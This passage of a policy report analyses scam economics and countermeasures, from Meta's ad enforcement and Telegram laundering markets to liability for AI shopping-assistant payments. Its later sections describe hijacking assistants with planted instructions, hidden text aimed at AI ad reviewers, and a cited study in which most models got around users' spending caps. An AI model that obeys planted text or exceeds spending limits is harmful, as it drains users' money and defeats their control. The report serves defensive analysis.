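Horwitz's experiment gives an idea of how high the surcharge would have to be. If he spent all of the roughly $300 he had planned to, each inquiry cost around $8. In the invented campaign, a scammer with human workers can afford $15 to attract a responder, and one with a language model almost $35. Meta would have to nearly double its price to drive out the first scammer and more than quadruple it to drive out the second. A smaller surcharge would mostly transfer part of the victims' money from the scammer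 to Meta.

Meta has shown that it can do more against banned advertising. Its Chinese customers bought $18.4 billion of advertising in 2024, and about 19% of that revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The share fell to 9% in the second half of the year while a special team worked on the problem. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. That rise makes it much more likely that the team's work caused the earlier fall. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

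Ten percentage points of Meta's Chinese revenue is about $1.8 billion a year. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million. A crackdown as large as the Chinese one would have cost nearly seven times as much over six months. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

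Fines have rarely been large enough to change this calculation for Meta. Its staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the advertisements with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Taiwan was an exception because it threatened fines larger than what Meta earned there. Making Meta liable for its users' losses in Europe and Britain might have a similar effect. An internal analysis estimated that this would cost up to $9.3 billion, close to the $9.9 billion that Meta might lose by verifying advertisers worldwide. British banks already bear such losses, although a British regulator found that Meta's platforms were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023.

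The European Union may now be able to impose a large enough fine on Meta. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that the company had broken EU law by failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam advertisements. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that the fine could reach 6% of global revenue, or more than $12 billion. Meta rejected the finding, saying it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year and already uses advertiser verification.

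Removal counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many advertisements scammers placed. User reports are more informative, and Stone said they had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But in 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, and people who get no response may stop reporting.

Public searches can mislead too. Japan considered making verification compulsory but did not. While it was considering this, Meta's staff found out which words people there used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. They repeated those searches and deleted the scams they found until they had found none for four days. Meta points out that this also removed the advertisements from Facebook and Instagram. But scams that used other words stayed up, so the deletions would have made the problem look smaller than it was.

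### Where Huione's merchants went

Huione Guarantee's merchants traded through chat groups on Telegram, so a single company could shut them all down. On 13 May 2025, Telegram deleted thousands of Huione's channels, along with those of its rival Xinbi. Earlier that month, the US Treasury had begun the process of designating Huione's parent company a "primary money laundering concern".

Huione was ready for a ban. According to Lawfare, it had launched its own cryptocurrency, which it claimed nobody could freeze, and bought a 30% stake in Tudou Guarantee, a smaller market. It announced that it was closing and sent its merchants to Tudou.

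Two firms that trace cryptocurrency disagree about how much money Huione received after Telegram banned it. Elliptic found that Huione's income fell to near zero and that Tudou soon took in as much as Huione had before, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that Huione still received $30 million a day, half of its 2024 peak. It had received the same amount just before the ban, so TRM's figures show no lasting fall. The firms may be labelling the same payments differently, since merchants who moved to Tudou kept their old cryptocurrency wallets.

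Both firms found that the trade as a whole survived. TRM found that Tudou's daily income rose nearly 70-fold and Xinbi's rose almost 90%. Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* quotes a report that the markets dropped briefly and then grew larger than ever, with Tudou and Xinbi together handling close to $2 billion a month.

Telegram's control over the markets was less useful than it looked, because opening a new channel costs almost nothing and merchants could tell their customers where they had moved. Xinbi even returned under its old account name. Robinson writes for RUSI that Telegram has since stopped banning guarantee markets, on the grounds that they help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad.

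Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, after handling another $14.6 billion. The closure may have done more damage than the ban. Xinbi's $35 million a day comes to just over $1 billion a month, about half of what the two markets had handled together. Some of Tudou's merchants probably moved to the dozens of smaller markets that Robinson mentions, which would make the real fall smaller. But arresting a market's owners, unlike deleting their channel, keeps them from opening another. China obtained the extradition of Huione's chairman in April.

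Sanctions alone had less visible effect. Britain imposed them on Xinbi in March 2026, yet its total transactions rose from the $21 billion reported in Robinson's commentary to at least $24 billion by September. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) describes the broader US action that followed. The United States imposed its own sanctions, obtained a warrant to seize Xinbi's Telegram channels, and took $52.8 million from 52 wallets with help from Tether. It also sanctioned the developers of a payment app and a messaging app that served Xinbi.

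The $52.8 million is only about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. The choice of wallets may matter more than the amount, because two of them, holding $12 million, collected payments from merchants. On Huione, launderers' deposits ranged from $20,000 to $70,000. A launderer who keeps 15% could earn back even the largest of these by laundering less than $500,000. But strangers have much less reason to trade through a market that can't protect the deposits it holds.

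Xinbi responded by announcing a move to a cryptocurrency that is harder to seize. Robinson expects it to try to relaunch but thinks the sanctions will make that very difficult. If the action has made launderers scarcer, the first sign should be a rise in the 10–20% discount at which scammers sell tainted cryptocurrency. The discount would be a better measure than the volume on any one market because it would show whether scammers were keeping less of each payment.

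### How the actions compare

Most of the largest reported falls come from authorities describing the success of their own measures. Independent researchers measured the effects of the McColo disconnection and the Telegram ban, and saw the business return both times. The actions below are ranked by the size and duration of their effects, largest first, with less weight given to falls that may reflect fraud moving elsewhere.

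| Action | Size of the fall | How long it lasted | Displacement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's advertiser checks and related measures | Up to 29% at once in Meta's tests; 94–96% for two kinds of scam over a year | At least a year | To users in other countries | Moderate: company tests and a ministry's figures |
| US block on car-warranty robocalls | 99% of one kind of call | At least several months | Not measured | Fairly weak: one app maker's figure |
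| Singapore's register of text senders | 64% of reported text scams | At least several months | Not measured | Fairly weak: began during a surge, alongside other measures |
| Disconnection of McColo | About 60% of spam | Four months, with recovery from the third week | To other hosts | Strong: several independent measurements |
| Meta's team for Chinese advertisers | About half of the revenue share from banned advertisements | Under a year | Not measured | Moderate: internal documents, and a rise after the team disbanded |
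| Closure of Tudou | At most about half of the two largest markets' volume | Some months | Probably to smaller markets | Weak: inferred from separate totals |
| Telegram's ban on Huione and Xinbi | A brief drop, then growth | Weeks to months | To Tudou and back to Xinbi | Strong on displacement, despite conflicting figures for Huione |
| US seizure and sanctions against Xinbi | Not yet known | Since September 2026 | Planned move to another cryptocurrency | Too early to judge |

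## Controls on assistants and agent payments

Scammers can use any language model to do their own work cheaply, but to deceive or hijack other people's assistants, they have to target the ones those people already use. Past controls did the most lasting damage to scammers when they couldn't easily replace what they had lost. This suggests that the makers of popular shopping assistants can do a lot to protect their own users, but much less to keep AI away from scammers.

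### Account bans and refusals

When an AI company finds scammers among its customers, it closes their accounts. This raises h, the handling cost, because they have to pay for new ones. Suppose a replacement costs $34, the earlier estimate for getting a deepfake past an identity check, and the company bans each account after 1,000 responders. The bans then add 3.4 cents to the two-cent cost of each conversation. To bring h back up to the $20 it costs with a human worker, the company would have to ban each account within two conversations.

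AI companies lose little revenue by banning scammers. At the price of Squire's conversations, the 2.36 million messages from the Chinese dating studio would have earned Anthropic about $4,700 over two weeks, or several times that if they included long chat histories. By comparison, Meta's staff thought clearly fraudulent advertisements brought in about $7 billion a year.

Banning a scammer's AI account would hurt the scammer more if the AI company also searched the chats for payment details and passed them to a bank. Mule accounts cost more to replace than AI accounts, and freezing a mule account lowers G, the amount the scammer keeps from each payer. This wouldn't work where a human closer takes over before anyone mentions an account number.

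Refusals also raise a scammer's costs only slightly, because the scammer can switch to a model that refuses less often. Refusals could inconvenience honest sellers who charge for delivery, too. Squire's 1,200 conversations were all scams, so they don't show how many honest sellers the strictest models would refuse.

### Open-weight models

The maker of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone with suitable hardware can run their own copy. The maker cannot ban these users, inspect their chats or recall the files. Users can also train their copies to stop refusing requests. In the British government's tests, models altered this way were far more helpful to would-be fraudsters.

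A scammer wouldn't need an especially good model, since one in the hypothetical campaign could lose half the payers and still earn as much as human workers did. Hardware wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, because the open models in the German phishing trial were small enough to run on a single graphics card.

Companies that rent out computers could shut down a scammer's server, but the McColo case suggests that the scammer would soon find another. Banning scammers from commercial models is still worthwhile against those who lack the skill to set up their own. These bans raise F, the fixed cost of starting, more than they raise h.

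### Defences against hijacking

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects its Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers and public reports. Engineers reproduce each attack, generate variations on it, and use these to retrain the model and the filters around it. They then run the attacks with and without each defence to see how much it helps.

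Retraining takes time, so Google also uses rules that engineers can change quickly. These rules can make the assistant ask for confirmation, remove suspicious web links, or restrict which actions the assistant may combine. A rule could, for example, stop the assistant from making a payment straight after reading a stranger's e-mail.

These defences lower s, the share of assistants that the scam manipulates, and quick repairs also shorten the time a scammer has to profit from a method. In the earlier example, a scammer needed 25 days to recover $2,000 spent on a method that always worked on Meta's assistant, Muse. A one-day repair would limit the scammer's income to about $80. Gavish reports that the retrained model resists more attacks without becoming less efficient, but gives no success rates or repair times, so outsiders can't tell how often Google repairs a weakness within a day.

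Unlike a ban, such a repair leaves the scammer with few alternatives, because a scammer who can no longer hijack Muse can't make its users switch to a weaker assistant. The scammer can still try to deceive Muse with an ordinary fake shop, which a filter for planted instructions won't catch.

### Add-ons and app stores

A malicious assistant that poses as a shopping helper usually reaches people through an app store or a browser's add-on directory. The store can inspect the software before listing it, remove it later, and sometimes disable copies already installed. But the instructions that control an assistant may be stored on the developer's own server, so an assistant that was harmless when a reviewer approved it could start recommending fake shops a month later.

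Older evidence suggests that removal can be slow. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that add-ons containing malware had stayed in Google's store for an average of 380 days. Suppose 10,000 people install a malicious shopping assistant and each makes one online purchase a week. The assistant suggests a fake shop for one purchase in fifty, one in ten of those suggestions leads to a purchase, and the scammer keeps $50 each time. The scammer would make $1,000 a week, or about $54,000 over 380 days. Complaints may not speed up removal, because buyers whose orders never arrive will probably blame the shop rather than the assistant.

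Stores also have to recognise developers who return under another name. Hsu and colleagues found clusters of add-ons with similar code, and suggest using this similarity to flag suspicious add-ons. But a language model can rewrite code cheaply, which should make this check less reliable. Stricter identity checks would raise D, the cost of preparing the scam, but they would also burden honest developers. A scammer could also get around them by buying an established add-on along with its users.

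### A scam page written for an advertisement reviewer

Advertising platforms use AI to decide which advertisements people see, and scammers can try to manipulate those systems too. The "military glasses" page tried this with hidden instructions for AI reviewers, though Unit 42 had no confirmed case of such instructions working on a real platform.

If it did work, the scammer would gain reach, N in the campaign equation. In Horwitz's experiment about one viewer in 550 responded, so an approved advertisement shown to 100,000 people might produce around 180 responders. Each is worth $20 to the invented campaign with human workers, so together they would bring in about $3,600. The advertising would cost roughly $130 at the average price implied by Meta's internal figures. If the platform used the same model for every advertisement, one successful text might get hundreds of advertisements approved.

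Hidden instructions to an ad reviewer should be easier to stop than the hijacking of a shopping assistant. A shopping assistant must act on much of what it reads, such as prices and delivery terms, but honest advertisers have little reason to hide instructions to a reviewer on their pages. A platform could therefore reject any page that contains them and make few mistakes. It could also have one system look for hidden text and another judge the offer, so that a scammer would have to get past both.

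### When honest shops turn assistants away

The Russian technology site iXBT reports that Amazon announced in September that it was blocking Muse, at about the same time as details of a serious flaw in Muse came out. Blocking assistants spares a shop the disputes they may cause, but it may also make assistants' remaining shopping trips riskier, because fake shops will go on accepting them. For example, if one trip in 1,000 reaches a fake shop, and honest shops that receive half of the other trips block assistants, about one in 500 of the remaining trips will reach a fake shop.

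### Approvals and spending limits

An approval screen lowers u, the share of manipulated payments that the user approves or never sees. American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* cites a survey by the payment software company Nuvei in which 72% of about 1,000 American adults wanted to approve every purchase. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control* reports that one consumer in ten would let an assistant complete a purchase alone.

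If one approval request in a thousand involves a scam, users will approve hundreds of honest purchases for each scam they should refuse, and many will stop reading the requests. A hijacked assistant that writes its own approval request can also describe a fake shop as a famous one. Software outside the assistant could instead write the request, using the payee's name and the amount from the payment itself and adding how long the shop has existed. Visa's *AI agents and security* recommends human review at key points and records of approval that auditors can check.

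Spending limits lower G. They also block honest purchases, and Forter's data on the size of assistant orders show roughly how many:

| Limit per order | Honest assistant orders blocked | Examples of scam charges still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | About 74% | $3 software licence, $45 shoes |
| $200 | About 28% | The same, and the $80 coat |
| $500 | About 10% | The same |

All three limits would have stopped the $5,000 PayPal demand, but no useful limit per order would stop the $3 licence. A monthly limit would cap the total from repeated small charges. European rules are somewhat similar. A bank may skip its usual two-part identity check for online payments of up to €30, but must check again after five in a row or once they total more than €100, depending on which limit it uses.

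Nine out of ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got around spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). Users are therefore safer with a spending limit that the bank or card network enforces than with one that the assistant could change.

Mastercard and the Spanish bank Santander have tried limits of this kind in a pilot described in Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift*. An assistant completed a live payment through the bank's systems, within limits and permissions set in advance. The pilot showed that such a payment is technically possible, but it did not show how much fraud the limits would prevent.

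### Card numbers for assistants

The card networks' main response is to give assistants their own payment credentials. A "token" replaces the card number, and the network can restrict it to one assistant or one shop. *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that Visa has agreed to let OpenAI's models use such tokens, and that Mastercard has worked with about 30 companies to release a framework for payments by software. American Express has completed "thousands" of test payments, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*.

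A payment token keeps a fake shop from reusing the buyer's card number elsewhere, but it doesn't recover the $80 the buyer paid for the coat. The token can also show the bank that an assistant placed the order. This helps honest users, because banks without such signals may decline legitimate purchases, according to *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker.

Card networks easily pass the first two historical tests, because there are few of them and a scammer who can no longer take card payments has trouble finding a substitute. Their incentives are mixed, because they want customers to trust assistants but also earn fees on each payment and are competing to set the standards. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes them as racing ahead while shoppers hesitate. A network that adds more checks than its rival may lose business to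 it.

### What a signed order proves

A bank may see what an assistant spent without knowing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) puts it. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, tries to fill that gap with digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, and the signature fails if anybody changes the document afterwards. Suppose a user wants an assistant to buy a coat while the user is asleep:

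1. The assistant turns the request into a written "mandate", such as a warm coat for under $100, with an expiry date.
2. The user checks the mandate and signs it with a key stored on their phone.
3. The assistant finds a coat, and the shop signs an offer that states the item, the price and the payee.
4. The assistant accepts the offer if it fits the mandate.
5. The card network and the bank receive a record stating that an assistant was involved and that the user was absent.
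6. The bank approves or declines the payment, and the signed documents are available if somebody disputes it.

If the user is awake, the assistant can show them the shop's offer, and the user signs that particular order.

The signatures prove that somebody with the user's phone agreed to certain terms and that the shop made a certain offer. If planted text makes the assistant order running shoes, the bank has a good reason to refuse because no mandate covers them. But planted text could also make the assistant choose the scammer's $95 coat over a real one, and that order would fit the mandate.

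The protocol protects even less against deception. A fake shop can sign an offer for a coat it doesn't have, and every document will match. The bank then has better evidence that the user authorised the payment, which could make a refund harder to get. However, the signed offer would also give the user written proof of what the shop promised to deliver.

Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* says that old assumptions about intent, authentication and liability no longer hold when assistants act for users. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, another way of recording what the user authorised. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is drafting a framework for cases in which "intent needs to be managed over time", according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026). For example,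 a user who asked an assistant for a coat in October may have bought one in a shop by November and no longer want the assistant to buy it.

A legal problem remains even with better records. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, asks how payment law, which relies on predictable instructions, can apply to assistants that may respond differently to the same request. It also asks whether a central body should require proof of an assistant's identity, much as banks must identify their customers. With an identity check, the bank would know which assistant was paying, but not whether a web page had just manipulated it.

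Most orders placed by assistants still go through shops' ordinary pages, outside these systems. A fake shop has no reason to adopt a protocol unless assistants refuse to buy without it.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

US banks have started to put the risk of agent payments on customers. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that since 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms have treated an outside assistant's instructions as the customer's own, even when the assistant exceeds its permission. Customers who withdraw that permission must keep proof and remain liable until they tell the bank. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said the bank can't always see when customers grant or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) covers the same change.

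JPMorgan Chase's terms forbid outside assistants from logging in with a customer's details, and make customers who let them in anyway bear the losses. Citi's terms hold customers liable even if someone hacks the assistant, but exempt the bank's own AI agents. The banks are reacting to current activity. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that they have detected personal assistants at work inside accounts.

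These terms apply only as far as the law allows. Regulation E caps a consumer's liability at $50, but only for unauthorised transfers. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the customer had given access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop transfers by that person. If this exception covers AI assistants, a user whose assistant is hijacked could bear the whole loss.

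The user can reasonably counter that the transfer was unauthorised. The official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access from the customer by fraud, and someone who hijacks an assistant has arguably done something similar. However, the thief never had the password, and the customer gave it to the assistant willingly. According to Colliander, no court or regulator has settled the question.

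Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, sees gaps in the law that Regulation E implements. California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers (PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026)).

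When an assistant is deceived into buying from a fraudulent shop, the user has more legal protection if it paid by credit card. US law lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even if the assistant chose the shop. A bank transfer to the same shop doesn't carry this protection, because the user gave the assistant permission to make it.

### Who bears the loss in Britain and the European Union

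British banks must refund unauthorised payments, apart from up to £35 in some cases, unless the customer was dishonest or grossly careless. A payment made by a hijacked assistant doesn't clearly fall under either this rule or the one on authorised push payment scams, because the customer gave the assistant permission to pay but nobody deceived the customer. Credit cards offer firmer protection, since the lender shares the shop's liability for goods priced above £100 and up to £30,000. The buyer of an £80 coat has to rely on a chargeback instead.

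The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls liability unresolved and says the UK financial regulator's Mills Review will need to address it. The association surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers. Most were preparing for assistants as customers, but far fewer thought they had the guidance they needed.

The European Union's rules give banks a stronger reason to check. Banks must normally use two-part identity checks for online payments, with a code tied to the exact amount and payee. If a bank doesn't require the check and the payment is unauthorised, the bank bears the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. A bank that lets assistants skip the check therefore takes on the risk that they are hijacked, if a hijacked payment counts as unauthorised. A payment made by a deceived assistant probably wouldn't count, because the assistant did what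 the user asked.

EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on further rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone impersonating the bank. Online platforms that left fraudulent content up after a warning would have to compensate the banks. Neither rule was designed for purchases that an AI assistant makes from a fake shop.

### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that shopping assistants could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that the banks supported the technology but thought it was developing faster than standards and consumer protection. They objected to assistants that type customers' card details into websites or steer people towards payment methods with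 weaker protection. According to iXBT, the banks also expected merchants to face a surge in chargebacks and disputes.

The banks want sellers and payment firms to know when an assistant is involved, and they want AI companies to explain how their assistants make decisions. They also ask for data safeguards, free choice of services, and systems that work together. These proposals would help a bank investigate a disputed order, but they don't settle who pays for it. The banks' report says that consumers aren't sure whether they will be protected. Within about two months, several large US banks, not all of them signatories, had told customers that they might not be protected.

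Banks also have commercial reasons to be wary of assistants. Colliander notes that assistants could move customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, which would make deposits more expensive for banks. The fraud risk is still real, but this commercial motive is a reason to be sceptical when a bank blocks outside assistants and promotes its own.

Reuters quotes no reply from AI or payment companies. In their own publications, the card networks agree with much of the diagnosis and propose their credentials and signed records as the solution. Mastercard reports that a majority of financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as assistants do more of the buying. In describing its defences, Google covers hijacking but not who should pay when those defences fail.

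### Would liability make assistants more careful?

None of the rules above clearly makes the assistant's maker pay, although the maker has the most control over the assistant. This matters for safeguards such as the one-sentence warning that Wu and colleagues tested. By the earlier estimate, in 10,000 trips the warning prevents two or three fraudulent payments and interrupts about 300 honest purchases.

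If the maker earns $2 per order and users abandon half of the interrupted purchases, the warning costs the maker $300 in lost commission. With coats priced at $80, it saves users about $190. A maker with no liability would therefore lose money by adding the warning, and even one that had to refund every victim would lose more in commission than it saved in refunds.

If the assistant applied the warning only to unfamiliar shops, and these made up a tenth of trips but included all the scam sites, the lost commission would fall to about $30. A maker that had to refund victims would then save $190 by giving up $30 in commission, while one without liability would still have no financial reason to give up any. Small honest shops would bear most of the remaining cost, because an assistant is least likely to know them.
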